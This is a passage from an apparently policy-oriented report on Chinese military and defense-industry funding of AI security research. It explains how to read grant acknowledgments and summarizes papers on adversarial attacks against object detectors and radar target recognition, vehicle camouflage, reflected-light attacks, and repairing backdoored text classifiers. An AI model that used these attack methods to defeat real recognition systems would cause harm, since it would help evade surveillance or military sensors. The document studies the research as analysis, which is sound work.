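The best clue to the partner's identity is in NSFC's *“叶企孙”科学基金* (2024), an extract from that year's guide. It lists 15 topics, numbered from 3 to 131, under the heading 航空工业 ("aviation industry") and names a contact person for each. The heading is also the usual short name of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state company that builds most of China's military aircraft. AVIC therefore very likely proposed these topics, and the gaps in the numbering suggest that other organizations proposed the missing topics.

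The 2026 topics also suggest that the fund is linked to the defense industry. They cover nuclear power, spacecraft, aircraft, ships, guns and propellants, and military electronics, which are the industries that SASTIND oversees. That link is well supported, but the identity of the co-funder is still a guess. SASTIND is a plausible candidate, and so is a group of state companies that share an office. However, an organization that proposes a topic does not necessarily pay for it, and neither the 2026 guide nor the 2024 extract identifies who contributes the money or how much.

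The 2026 guide includes military topics but contains nothing on attacks against AI models. Only two of its 118 topics fall under the NSFC's code for artificial intelligence. One is about training people to recognize targets quickly in images, and the other is about tracking small objects using methods based on animal vision.

The closest topic, number 102, is about drones that face "information confrontation" from space, air and ground. The winning team must model the attacks, teach the drone to recognize them and keep learning in flight, trace the attacks to their source, and test a prototype in the air. The guide doesn't specify the kind of attack. It could be jamming, false navigation signals or corrupted data, and a team could also include patterns that fool the drone's camera.

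Another topic uses a neural network to detect attacks on the fiber-optic links that synchronize distant clocks, but it does not involve protecting the neural network itself.

### The security ministries

There is even less evidence about funding from the police and intelligence agencies. Chinese papers on network security sometimes acknowledge the National 242 Information Security Program (国家242信息安全计划). Its subject overlaps with the work of both security ministries, but its name does not show who awards the grants or what kind of security research they fund.

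Some joint-fund partners are just as hard to identify. The round that NYU Shanghai announced in May 2026 also lists the vaguely named China General Technology Research Institute, without describing the institute or the research it wants. The listing shows that the institute co-funds civilian research, but not that the money comes from a security service.

### CETC's topics on AI security

The China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) is a state-owned company that makes radar and other military electronics. In 2019 it joined two oil companies as a partner in the NSFC's enterprise joint fund. According to the NSFC's *关于发布国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金2019年度项目指南的通告* (2019), CETC contributed 80 million yuan, the oil companies 118 million between them, and the NSFC 49.5 million. The NSFC's share was 20%, less than half of its share in NSAF.

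CETC's part of the guide lists 42 topics under artificial intelligence, two of which are clearly about AI security.

Topic 9 covers the security of AI systems as pieces of engineering. Its premise is that these systems contain many components with exploitable flaws, which give an attacker more ways in. The winners were to develop tools that find these flaws automatically and repair them, and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

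Topic 10 is about attacks on deep learning models and the defenses against them. The research has three parts:

- how to generate adversarial attacks, with one framework that covers many types;
- how to defend against them, again with a single framework and with several defenses working together;
- experiments that pit the attacks against the defenses in image recognition, signal processing and network analysis, to measure how well each works.

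The guide explicitly calls for both attacks and defenses, a detail that a grant's title seldom reveals, but it does not show what CETC planned to do with them. Signal processing is central to radar and military communications, so a defense use is plausible. But CETC also sells to civilian agencies, and its other topics in the same guide include court judgments, air traffic control, government data and crowd surveillance. The guide shows that a defense company wanted this research, but not that the PLA had asked for it.

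The NSFC published the guide on March 4, 2019, and took applications from April 8 to 12. Applicants needed a senior academic post and experience in basic research, which ruled out graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The applicant's university checked the application and sent it to the NSFC. The Ye Qisun fund required applicants to work with a company, but here the NSFC only encouraged it. Funded projects were to run from January 1, 2020, to the end of 2023.

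If the owner of a project's results agreed, CETC could have priority in using them for five years. The company could also demand to review, before publication, any part of a paper that touched on its production or technical secrets. Published papers from this fund may therefore leave out the details that matter most to CETC, although the rule gave the company no general right to suppress a paper.

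CETC's 80 million yuan would pay for about 30 projects at 2.6 million each, and the NSFC's contribution would add a few more. That is fewer than the 42 topics, so some topics probably received nothing. If topics 9 and 10 each led to one project of average size, AI security received about 5.2 million yuan, or roughly $750,000, over four years. The guide was published before the awards, so it cannot confirm this.

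The 2018 pre-research list has no topic on AI security, the 2019 CETC list has two, and the 2026 Ye Qisun guide has none. These differences don't establish a trend over time, because the lists come from different funders with different needs. CETC sells complete electronic systems and has to worry about their security, whereas most Ye Qisun topics concern engines, materials and hulls.

The funding calls also understate how much of this research the programs support, because a professor who wins a grant for drone control or target recognition can spend part of it on adversarial examples. The resulting paper will acknowledge the program, even though its call never mentioned adversarial examples.

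## What do grant acknowledgments show, and what do they hide?

Most Chinese computer science papers end with a sentence or two naming the programs that funded the work and the grant numbers. When a grant comes from one of the military's own programs, this acknowledgment is often its only public trace. It can show that a civilian professor had defense funding while publishing on, say, adversarial patches, but it reveals little about the terms of the grant.

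### Markers of defense money

The table lists words and numbers that can point to a defense funder. The last column shows how confident a reader can be, from each marker alone, that a defense body provided some of the money.

| Marker in the funding line | Usual meaning | Basis for the reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basic Strengthening Program", "Foundation Strengthening Program" or "173 Program"; numbers containing JCJQ | The CMC's Science and Technology Commission | Program name; JCJQ abbreviates *jichu jiaqiang* (基础加强) | High |
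| "Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone" or "Innovation Zone" | The same commission | Program name | High if "defense" appears, otherwise moderate |
| "Equipment Pre-research" or "Equipment Advance Research"; long numbers starting with 614 | The CMC's Equipment Development Department | Program name; topic numbers in the department's 2018 list | High for the name, low for the number |
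| "National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program"; numbers containing JCKY | SASTIND | Program name; JCKY abbreviates *jichu keyan* (基础科研) | High |
| "NSAF" or "National Safety Academic Fund" | The nuclear weapons laboratory CAEP and the NSFC | The two organizations' own history of the fund | High |
| "Ye Qisun Science Foundation" | The NSFC and an unnamed partner | Military topics in the NSFC's guides | Fairly high for a link to the defense industry, low for who pays |
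| "Science and Technology on … Laboratory" | Often a defense key laboratory | A common English form of such names | Moderate; check the Chinese name |
| "Enterprise Innovation and Development Joint Fund"; U, two digits and B | The NSFC and a large state company | NSFC guides; the pattern of grant numbers | Low until the company is known |
| "National 242 Information Security Program" | Network security research | Program name only | Low |
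| Any other number starting with U | One of the NSFC's joint funds | NSFC numbering | None without a lookup |

English versions of these names vary because each author translates the Chinese independently, and the word "defense" can easily drop out. SASTIND's program then becomes the "National Basic Scientific Research Program", which is one word away from the National Basic Research Program of China, a civilian program that scientists call "973". A search for "defense" will miss the shortened name, and a careless search for "basic research" will wrongly include the civilian program.

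The English names of laboratories can also hide a link to defense. A "State Key Laboratory" is normally civilian, while many defense key laboratories have English names that begin with "Science and Technology on" and never mention defense. The Chinese name is a better guide, since it usually contains 国防 ("national defense") or 国防科技 ("defense science and technology"). Even then, a laboratory's name in a funding line may mean only that it gave a small grant to an outside professor.

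Some cryptic, official-looking grant numbers refer to ordinary civilian funding. For example, 2017YFA0700904 and 2020AAA0104304 are grants from the National Key Research and Development Program. Such numbers appear in a large share of Chinese AI papers and are not evidence of military involvement.

### What a "U" number means

The NSFC gives grants from its joint funds a number that starts with U. Some of these funds have military partners, but most joint-fund projects have nothing to do with the armed forces, so the U alone doesn't show that a project has military funding.

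In 2023 the NSFC approved 1,160 joint-fund projects worth about 3.16 billion yuan, according to 李, 孟 and colleagues (2024) in *2023年度国家自然科学基金联合基金项目申请受理、评审与资助情况综述*, a review of that year's joint funds. Of these, 710 (61%) came from the regional joint fund, whose partners are provinces and cities. Another 182 came from the enterprise joint fund, which then had 12 state companies as partners. These included CETC and China's main builder of space rockets, but also oil companies, power grid companies, a hydropower developer and the phone company China Mobile. The remaining 268 came from funds for particular sectors, with partners that ranged from CAEP to the weather service and the civil aviation authority.

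The review does not always break awards down by partner, but it does count the topics that each fund offered. NSAF and the Ye Qisun fund together offered 153 of the year's 1,608 topics, or about 10%. Adding every enterprise topic, including those on oil and hydropower, brings the share to 25%. If nothing else is known about a 2023 grant whose number starts with U, its partner is probably civilian. This estimate is rough because it is based on topics rather than awards, and AI security may attract a different mix of partners from geology or medicine.

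Knowing which university holds a grant isn't enough to identify its funder either. Beihang trains engineers for the defense industry, but its grant U20A20390 comes from the regional joint fund.

To find out which joint fund a number belongs to, a reader can take these steps:

1. Read the year. The two digits after the U normally give the year of the award, so U19 means 2019.
2. Look at what follows. Since the NSFC reorganized its joint funds, which it began to do in 2018, an A has generally meant the regional fund and a B the enterprise fund. Two more digits generally mean a sector fund. Older numbers follow other patterns.
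3. Search for the full number in the NSFC's project database, which gives the title, leader and grant type for many projects, though not all.
4. Search for the number in other papers, in Chinese as well as English. One author may write only the number where another spells out the name of the fund.
5. Check the university's news pages and the professor's CV, which often list grants under their full Chinese names.
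6. Compare the project with the fund's guide for that year. A match in subject can suggest which partner proposed the topic, but it is an inference.

Steps 3 to 5 can identify the fund. If they fail, the reader is left with the pattern of the number and a guess.

### Three papers from Tsinghua

Tsinghua University in Beijing has some of China's best-known researchers on adversarial examples. Three of their papers list grant U19B2034, and one also lists U2341228.

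The paper with both numbers, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), is about protecting object detectors, the models that find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and label it. Li, Chen and Hu first attacked detectors that other researchers had presented as robust. They used projected gradient descent with smaller steps than earlier tests had used, but the same limit on the size of the change to the picture. The inventors of one defense had reported a detection score of 41.5 out of 100 under attack. Under the new attack it scored 0.7, which was worse than a detector with no defense.

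Li and colleagues then found a better way to train a detector. A detector has a "backbone", which turns the image into useful features, and other parts that use those features to locate and label objects. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on a large collection of ordinary images. Li and colleagues started with one that had already been adversarially trained, then adversarially trained the whole detector. A widely used detector's score rose from 19.0 to 32.2 under one attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. They released the code and the trained models.

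The acknowledgments list the two NSFC grants and a machine learning center that Tsinghua runs with the German company Bosch, but no joint fund, partner or military program. The applications discussed are self-driving cars, video surveillance and face recognition, and the test images come from standard collections of everyday photographs.

The second paper, *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), presents an attack designed to make objects vanish from a detector's output by changing as few pixels as possible. Earlier attacks on detectors often used square patches or grids. This one changes pixels along the object's outline, because detectors depend heavily on outlines. In one photograph, changing 2% of the pixels in the area a woman occupied hid her from a detector. Across nine detectors whose weights the researchers knew, changing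 less than 5% of the object's area was enough to disrupt detection.

They also used the substitute method described earlier to attack 15 detectors without using those models' weights. The share of objects the 15 models found fell by an average of 22 percentage points with three older detectors as substitutes, and by 12 points with three newer ones. The attack therefore carried over to unfamiliar models, but they still found most of the objects.

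Its authors come from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the technology company Alibaba. They thank 16 sources of support: three grants from the National Key Research and Development Program, seven from the NSFC, one each from Beijing and Shanghai, joint programs with Alibaba and the phone maker OPPO, a Tsinghua institute and a computing center. U19B2034 is one of the seven NSFC grants. They don't say which grant supported which author or experiment. The Shanghai grant presumably belongs to the Shanghai authors, but only their location suggests this.

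The third paper, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020), presents the method from Yinpeng Dong's thesis, which trains a model against a distribution of altered images. Under a 20-step attack on a standard set of small images, the method reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for a strong version of ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues also warned that robust models could make it harder for people to hide from unauthorized recognition systems, a concern about surveillance rather than war.

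Dong and colleagues thank 11 sources of support, including grant U19B2034, a joint program with Huawei, computing support from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, and fellowships for Dong from Microsoft Research Asia and Baidu. Calling the paper defense-funded because of that one grant would, by the same reasoning, mean also calling it NVIDIA-funded and Microsoft-funded.

### Who was behind the two grants?

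The grant number U19B2034 fits the enterprise joint fund's 2019 round, whose guide listed CETC and two oil companies as partners. A group that studies image recognition is a much more natural partner for CETC than for an oil company. The three papers also cover both attacks on deep learning models and defenses for them, as CETC's topic did. The dates fit too, since projects in that round were to start in January 2020 and Dong and colleagues published later that year.

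All of this evidence is circumstantial. None of the three papers mentions CETC, other companies may have joined the fund later in 2019, and most of CETC's topics were not about AI security. The uncertainty also grows with each step, from the fund to the company to the topic. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 95% sure that "U19B" means the enterprise fund, 85% sure that the company is CETC if the fund is right, and 40% sure that the grant was for the topic on attacks and defenses if both are right. The reader should then be 0.95 × 0.85, or 81%, sure about CETC, but only 32% sure about the topic.

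Even if CETC was the partner, it would not follow that the PLA wanted the research, since CETC has civilian customers too.

Less is clear about U2341228. The 23 points to 2023, and the digits after it suggest a sector fund. The sector funds offered 343 topics that year:

| Sector funds in 2023 | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ye Qisun fund | 134 | 39% |
| NSAF | 19 | 6% |
| Civil aviation, weather, railways, geology and the Yangtze River | 169 | 49% |
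| General technology research | 21 | 6% |

By these proportions alone, the chance of a link to the defense industry is close to 50%. The paper's subject makes a link somewhat more likely, since object detection is more useful for drones and aircraft than for geology, but steps 3 to 5 above are the way to settle it. If the funder were the Ye Qisun fund, the money could be traced little further, because 李 and colleagues list a partner for each of the other sector funds but not for that one.

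The date of U2341228 also makes it unclear what the grant paid for. Li and colleagues first released their paper in 2023. If the 2023 grant round followed the same calendar as the 2019 round, the project started in January 2024, after the main experiments. The current version cites work from 2025, so the grant may have paid for revisions, or they may have acknowledged it because they held it when they revised the text. U19B2034 would have run from 2020 to the end of 2023, so it could have paid for the original work.

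### How defense money goes missing

Classified research doesn't appear in grant acknowledgments because it isn't published. A laboratory may publish a general method, tested on photographs of buses and pedestrians, and give its funder a secret report on how the same method works on radar images of ships. The public paper would look like one with no military use. Nobody can estimate from published papers how often this happens.

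Funders' rules also leave room for incomplete acknowledgments. In its 2026 guide to the Ye Qisun fund, the NSFC tells grant holders to credit the fund and give the grant number in papers, patents, software and press reports, or to provide a relevant explanation (或作有关说明). The guide doesn't define this alternative. It may simply be meant for products, such as software, that have no place for a grant number, but it may also allow a vaguer credit when the full name would attract attention.

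Authors can also leave out a grant without being told to. Foreign governments watch Chinese universities for military ties, so a scientist who hopes to keep working with colleagues abroad has a reason to mention only civilian grants. A scientist can also partly hide a grant by giving its number without naming the program, but many authors do this for convenience, and an outsider can't tell which motive applies.

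Some gaps in the funding record have ordinary causes. At many AI conferences, reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper, so authors remove the funding line before they submit and put it back in the final version. The early version therefore lists no funders. Chinese-language journals often print the grants at the foot of the first page instead of at the end of the paper, and an automatic search may miss them there.

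Military scientists can also hold civilian grants. According to the NSAF history by Wang and colleagues, science funds supported five projects at CAEP, the weapons laboratory, with 1.9 million yuan in 2000. By 2020 they supported 180 a year, with more than 100 million yuan. Some of this may be NSAF money, which the history doesn't list separately. But a paper from the laboratory may list only an ordinary NSFC number, and a search for defense programs would then classify it as civilian. PLA scientists may also need no grant for a study their institute funds from its own budget. A count must therefore be based on authors' employers as well as their funders.

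### How a paper can look more military than it is

Acknowledgments can also overstate a funder's role, mostly because researchers list too many grants. A grant holder has to show results at the end of a project, and a paper that credits the grant counts as a result. Adding a grant number is easy, and omitting one could make the project look unproductive. A professor with five grants may therefore list all five on every paper from the group, including one from a student's side project that none of the funders had heard of.

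Collaboration makes the lists longer still, because each co-author brings grants. The acknowledgment doesn't show which author holds which grant, so one author with a defense grant can make a paper by ten people look defense-funded. This can affect many institutions. Wang and colleagues count 524 foreign institutions whose researchers wrote papers credited to NSAF.

Separate groups can also cite the same grant number. The paper by Li and colleagues shares no author with the other two Tsinghua papers, yet all three cite U19B2034. Either one project had several teams or people in the department shared the number, and in both cases counting papers would overstate the number of grants.

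Acknowledgments can also mislead when they credit access to equipment. Since 2019, NSAF's smaller grants have gone to outside scientists who use CAEP's large machines. Wang and colleagues report 47 such projects on four facilities, including a research reactor that provided 765 hours of radiation and a laser that fired 31 shots at targets. A physicist may credit NSAF because the grant paid for time on the weapons laboratory's machine, even though the research is ordinary physics. The same confusion can arise, to a lesser degree, with AI papers. Dong and colleagues thank NVIDIA for access to its hardware, and Zhang and colleagues thank a computing center, but neither credit suggests that the provider chose the research.

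### How to count defense-funded papers

The reviews of Chinese military writing discussed earlier don't measure how much AI security research defense bodies pay for. Anyone who tries to count the papers will find that the result depends heavily on the rules. The Tsinghua papers show how much:

| Paper | Sources of support | Defense programs named | Share if U19B2034 gets equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
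| Li and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Dong and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 1/11 |

Under a strict rule that counts only papers naming a defense program, none of the papers here are defense-funded. Under a loose rule that counts any paper with a grant number starting with U, three are. A third approach could be to assume that CETC was behind U19B2034, treat CETC as a defense funder, and divide each paper equally among its sources of support. The total would be 1/3 + 1/16 + 1/11, or about half a paper. Equal shares are certainly wrong in detail, since a fellowship and a large project do not cost the same, but they prevent a whole paper from being counted as defense-funded because of one grant in a list of 16.

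A useful count would start with a defined set of papers, such as every paper on adversarial examples or backdoors that has appeared at a few major conferences and journals since 2018 and has at least one author at a Chinese civilian university. Researchers would take the funding line from the final version of each paper, and from the Chinese version if there is one. They would then look up every U number, record each author's employer, and sort the papers into three groups: those with a named defense program or laboratory, those with a joint fund whose partner is probably a defense body, and those with neither. Two people should sort the same sample separately to see how often they disagree.

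Researchers who count defense-funded papers should also publish the list of papers, because the total can be nearly right even when the list is wrong. Suppose that 100 papers in a set of 1,000 had defense funding. If a search for funding markers in the acknowledgments finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, the count is 105. That is close to the true total, but 43% of the flagged papers had no defense funding.

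Researchers could check the count by starting from grants instead of papers. If they can establish that a grant number belongs to a CETC project on attacks and defenses, they can collect every paper that credits it and read the experiments. Papers on adversarial examples probably came out of that project, while papers on an unrelated subject such as medical images more likely cite the number because an author held the grant. This would show how loosely a department uses its grant numbers and how far to discount the rest of the count. It would still miss papers that omit the number.

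## What AI security research does the military do in its own institutions?

PLA scientists often credit only civilian grants in their papers, but they also list their employers. Researchers at NUDT and AMS have published methods for hiding cars from object detectors, fooling radar target recognition and removing backdoors from language models. NUDT has also won a contest in a separate field, building software that automatically finds and repairs flaws in other software.

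### NUDT and AMS as research bodies

NUDT works much like a civilian technical university, with colleges, professors and doctoral students, but it belongs to the PLA. Its AI security research doesn't seem to be based in a single college. The papers described below come from at least three: Electronic Science, System Engineering, and Aerospace Science and Engineering.

The AMS papers come from the academy's Defense Innovation Institute (国防科技创新研究院) in Beijing. Translators also call it the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, so a search for one English name can miss papers that use the other.

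NUDT and AMS share researchers with each other and with civilian universities. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a study of vehicle camouflage, has eight authors. Seven list the AMS institute as their employer, but three of those seven give NUDT email addresses. The eighth, first author Donghua Wang, lists Zhejiang University, a civilian institution. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), Wang lists both Zhejiang and AMS, and a co-author lists both AMS and NUDT. Counting papers by institution would therefore count some of them twice.

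NUDT and AMS took roughly their present form in 2017, when Xi's military reforms reached the PLA's academies. NUDT absorbed several smaller military colleges. AMS, previously known mainly for work on strategy and doctrine, took over technical institutes from other parts of the PLA. The same reforms created the Defense Innovation Institute.

In April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. NUDT and AMS had not been part of it, so the change probably affected the users of their research more than the researchers. It is unclear whether the reorganization changed what either institution studies.

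### Camouflage for a whole car

The camouflage study addresses a weakness of adversarial patches. A patch on a car's door does nothing when the camera sees the car from behind or when a tree or another car blocks the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a pattern that covers the whole car except the windows, tires and lights.

They started with a three-dimensional computer model of a car and software that could draw it from any angle. The software could also work out how a change to any spot of paint would change the finished picture. They pasted the painted car into street scenes from a driving simulator and showed the result to a detector called YOLO-V3, whose weights they knew. Then they adjusted the paint to reduce three things:

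- how well the detector's box overlapped the car;
- the detector's confidence that the box contained any object;
- its confidence that the object was a car.

A further term kept neighboring spots similar in color, so that the pattern would look smoother. The training set had 12,500 simulated images.

The group tested the finished pattern on four detectors it had not used during design. It first used 3,000 simulated images, then 144 phone photos of a toy car covered with the printed pattern. The table gives the percentage of images in which each detector correctly found the car.

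| Detector | Simulator, plain car | Simulator, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92 | 32 | 100 | 65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86 | 34 | 89 | 24 |
| SSD | 82 | 29 | 78 | 29 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89 | 31 | 97 | 29 |

In the simulator, the camouflage cut the average detection rate from 87% to 31%. In the toy car tests, YOLO-V5 found the car every time when an earlier pattern covered only the roof, hood and doors, and still found it in about two-thirds of the pictures when the camouflage covered the whole car. These tests used a toy on a table, which is much easier to photograph than a truck on a muddy road.

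In a separate test with simulated images, the camouflage nearly always worked at close range, but its success rate fell to between 69% and 92% at a middle distance, depending on the viewing direction. The camera pointed down at angles of up to 50 degrees, so the results are relevant to a low-flying drone but not to an aircraft or satellite directly overhead.

The group claimed that the camouflage looked natural to people. Two years later, four of the same authors cited it as an example of a physical attack with a conspicuous pattern that was likely to alert people. Painting a truck this way might hide it from software but make it easier for people to see.

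### Attacks with reflected light

The group makes that criticism in its next attack paper, *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The new attack uses a mirror to throw a colored shape onto an object, so it leaves no paint or sticker behind. Earlier attacks with projectors and lasers worked poorly in daylight, but this one can use the sun as its light source. The four authors that *RFLA* shares with the camouflage study all gave an AMS affiliation in the 2022 survey.

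A computer searches for the position, shape, color and transparency that make the classifier least confident in the right answer. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. In tests on 1,000 standard images and six classifiers, digitally added shapes with three to six corners caused a wrong answer in 98% to more than 99% of cases. The better of two earlier patch methods averaged 72%, although the group suspected that its own versions of those methods did worse than the originals.

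An attacker would need to query the target model or rely on a substitute. Images designed for one of the six classifiers fooled the other five about half the time. That success rate is much lower than 99%, and it is a better guide to what an army could expect against an enemy's model.

In a small physical test, the group printed six pictures, shone eight colors of light on each, and photographed them from two meters away. With sunlight, 39 of the 48 photographs (81%) fooled the classifier, and with a flashlight, 42 (88%) did. These rates come from only six pictures, all flat sheets of paper. Wang and colleagues expected fog and rain to weaken the attack, and suggested that a system with more than one kind of sensor could resist it.

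The reflected-light and camouflage papers credit the same two NSFC grants, 11725211 and 52005505. The first digit of an ordinary NSFC grant number normally shows the field, with 1 for the physical sciences and 5 for engineering, not information science. So the grants were probably for other work, and the authors may have used them more broadly. The camouflage paper also credits a third NSFC grant and a postgraduate grant from Hunan, NUDT's home province. Neither paper names a military program.

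### Why radar images are different

Most civilian test images are photographs taken near the ground, with the object large and roughly centered. From the air, a vehicle looks small, can point in any direction, and shows mostly its roof. Researchers at NUDT have pointed out that studies of physical attacks on cameras usually assume a short distance, such as the range of a self-driving car's camera.

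A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path into an image. Armies value it because it works at night and through clouds. The brightness of each point in the image shows how strongly that spot reflected the pulse back to the radar. Metal corners look bright, smooth surfaces that deflect the pulse look dark, and a vehicle casts a radar shadow. A small change in the viewing angle can make some bright points fade and others appear.

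A tank in a radar image may be little more than a group of bright points and a shadow. In *SRAW-Attack*, a study from the civilian Fudan University, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain that because radar images contain so little information, an attacker often has to make more visible changes than in a photograph. A printed pattern that works on cameras doesn't work on radar, which doesn't register color, so an attacker has to change the radar echo instead.

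Training data is scarce too. Radar images of tanks are harder to collect than photographs of cars because they require an aircraft, a radar and access to tanks. Researchers usually use MSTAR, a public collection from a program funded by the US military. The part that NUDT used has 2,747 training images of ten vehicles, mostly Soviet designs. The radar could distinguish details only down to about one foot across, or about 1/23 the length of a seven-meter tank.

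### NUDT's attack on radar target recognition

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, all from NUDT, objected that earlier researchers had simply applied attacks designed for photographs to radar images. Those attacks change individual pixels, but nobody can reach into an enemy's radar and do that. Peng and colleagues asked instead what would happen if a few extra reflecting objects stood on or near the vehicle. They looked for

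max over Θ of L(x + I(Θ), y).

As before, x is the image, y is the correct label and L is the classifier's error. Θ describes up to three reflectors with seven numbers each, including strength, position and length, and I(Θ) is the radar image they would produce. The attacker therefore controls at most 21 numbers rather than all 7,744 pixels. A standard model of how simple shapes reflect radar waves keeps the results physically plausible.

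They tested the attack on 1,000 images that eight classifiers had all labeled correctly. One simulated reflector fooled the classifiers 54% of the time on average, two did so 77% of the time, and three 87%. In one example, a classifier mistook an artillery vehicle for a tank with 97% confidence. When Peng and colleagues designed three reflectors for one classifier and tried them on another, the average success rate fell to 26%.

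The reflectors also survived image processing better than most pixel changes did. A common noise-removal filter cut the success rate of three reflectors from 87% to 63%, while it cut the rate for projected gradient descent from 54% to 8%.

Peng and colleagues also tested a defense. They trained one of the classifiers on images with fake reflectors and compared it with a version trained on images with pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

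| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on fake reflectors | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| One reflector | 40 | 81 | 39 |
| Two reflectors | 18 | 63 | 19 |
| Three reflectors | 8 | 46 | 11 |
| Pixel changes | 42 | 13 | 87 |

Each kind of training helped a great deal against the attack it was meant for, but little or not at all against the other. Training on reflectors made the classifier more vulnerable to pixel changes. A radar system with the standard defense from civilian research could therefore look robust in tests and still be easy to fool with metal objects in a field. Even after training on reflectors, the classifier was wrong more than half the time against three reflectors.

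Peng and colleagues did all of this on computers, without building reflectors or flying a radar over them, and listed a real-world test as future work. Small errors in a reflector's position made the simulated attack less effective, so a physical reflector would have to be in the right place. The attacker would also need some idea of the enemy radar's resolution and viewing angle.

Peng and colleagues say that target recognition for military and homeland security use has to be reliable as well as accurate. But they list funding only from civilian programs: one grant from the National Key Research and Development Program, two from the NSFC and one from a talent program run by the city of Changsha.

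### Removing backdoors from language models

NUDT researchers also work on language models. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair a text classifier after someone has poisoned its training data. The attack works like the yellow square on the stop signs, except that the trigger is part of the text, such as a rare word.

For image classifiers, defenders can reconstruct a trigger by starting with random noise and adjusting it a little at a time until it flips the model's answers. This doesn't work with text, because there is no word halfway between two others. The NUDT team gave the job to Llama 3.3, a large language model from the American company Meta. The process has four steps:

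1. Train the classifier on the suspect data, and note the sentences on which its confidence changes most in the early stages. Poisoned sentences are easy to learn, so they tend to stand out, and the most common label among them is probably the attacker's.
2. Show Llama sentences with that label and ask it to look for a suspicious pattern.
3. Have Llama insert the suspected trigger into sentences with other labels. If the classifier switches to the attacker's label, the guess is good. If not, Llama gets the result and tries again.
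4. Add the reconstructed trigger to sentences throughout the training data, keep the labels those sentences already had, and train the classifier again.

The last step resembles adversarial training, with the trigger in place of a small change to an image:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, G(x), y) ].

Here x is a sentence and G(x) is the same sentence with the reconstructed trigger. The classifier can only do well on both if it learns to ignore the trigger.

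The team tried four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular grammatical structure. The training data came from movie reviews, offensive posts and news stories. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average. The new method cut that to 14%, compared with 28% for the best of four older defenses. The abstract gives the reduction as 76.2%, but the detailed results work out to 79 percentage points. Accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 89%.

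Llama's repeated attempts were essential. In one set of tests, the short-sentence attack succeeded 8% of the time when Llama could make repeated attempts, and every time when it was limited to its first guess.

The averages include some poor results. When the trigger was a grammatical structure in movie reviews, the repair cut accuracy on clean text from 91% to 70%. The main tests assumed that the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the training data, and the lowest share the team tried was a tenth. If an attacker changed far fewer sentences, Llama would have much less poisoned text to draw on.

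More importantly, the study used a large language model to investigate, but the model it protected was BERT, a small classifier that Google released in 2018. A hidden trigger in a chatbot or agent could cause many more kinds of bad behavior than choosing the wrong label, and the defender would have no short list of labels to check.

The paper lists funding from the NSFC and NUDT's own Innovation Research Foundation. The foundation's grant is a rare visible example of the PLA paying its own scientists directly, the first funding route described earlier. The grant number doesn't show the amount or whether anyone outside the university requested the work.

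### Attack, defense and secrecy

Of these five papers by PLA researchers, the survey, the camouflage study and the reflected-light study are mainly about attack. The radar paper covers both attack and defense, though most of its experiments test the attack. The backdoor paper is mainly about defense. The three attack papers share four authors, so they represent a single line of research. Five papers are also far too few to show how the PLA divides its effort between the two.

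The papers present even attack research as a contribution to safety. In the survey, Wang and colleagues review 69 papers on physical attacks and argue that systems can't be made robust until such attacks have been thoroughly explored. They also hope their review will help others develop stronger attacks. Civilian researchers, too, justify attack research on safety grounds, and the NUDT radar study supports this reasoning, since its classifier could not be trained to resist fake reflectors until someone had worked out what they would look like. But the stated motive doesn't rule out the offensive uses described earlier.

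The survey also calls for standard datasets and a common procedure for physical tests. The group's own experiments show the need, because results from a test with a toy car can't be compared with results from a test with six sheets of paper.

Military scientists presumably need permission to publish attacks, so somebody probably judged the contents of each published paper safe to release, though other parts of the same project may be secret. As one would expect after such a review, the five papers describe general methods and use public data, some of it American. None reports a test on a Chinese military radar, a full-size vehicle or a target recognizer that the PLA uses.

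The missing tests may never have happened, or they may be secret. Peer review doesn't show which, because reviewers judge only the work they receive.

An army has good reason to keep a finished attack secret, because an opponent that knows what the attack looks like can train its models against it. The NUDT researchers did this when they raised their classifier's accuracy against three reflectors from 8% to 46%. An army with a camouflage pattern that worked on real trucks would lose some of its advantage by publishing it. Publishing a general method gives away less, and it helps scientists build careers and attract students. So the open papers are better evidence of what PLA researchers know how to do than of what the PLA can use in a war.

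### Automated hacking contests

The PLA also works on software that protects or attacks ordinary computer programs. Chinese policy documents often treat this work as AI security, although the software at risk is not an AI model. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a CSET study, describes the contests China has held to develop such tools.

The model was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in Las Vegas in 2016. Seven computer systems had to find flaws in software, patch their own copies and exploit the flaws in their rivals' copies without human help. The next day the winner, Mayhem, entered a contest against 14 human teams. It led some of them for a time but finished last. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a Chinese government think tank, compared Mayhem's performance to the AlphaGo program's victory over a champion Go player, and urged China to develop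 similar systems.

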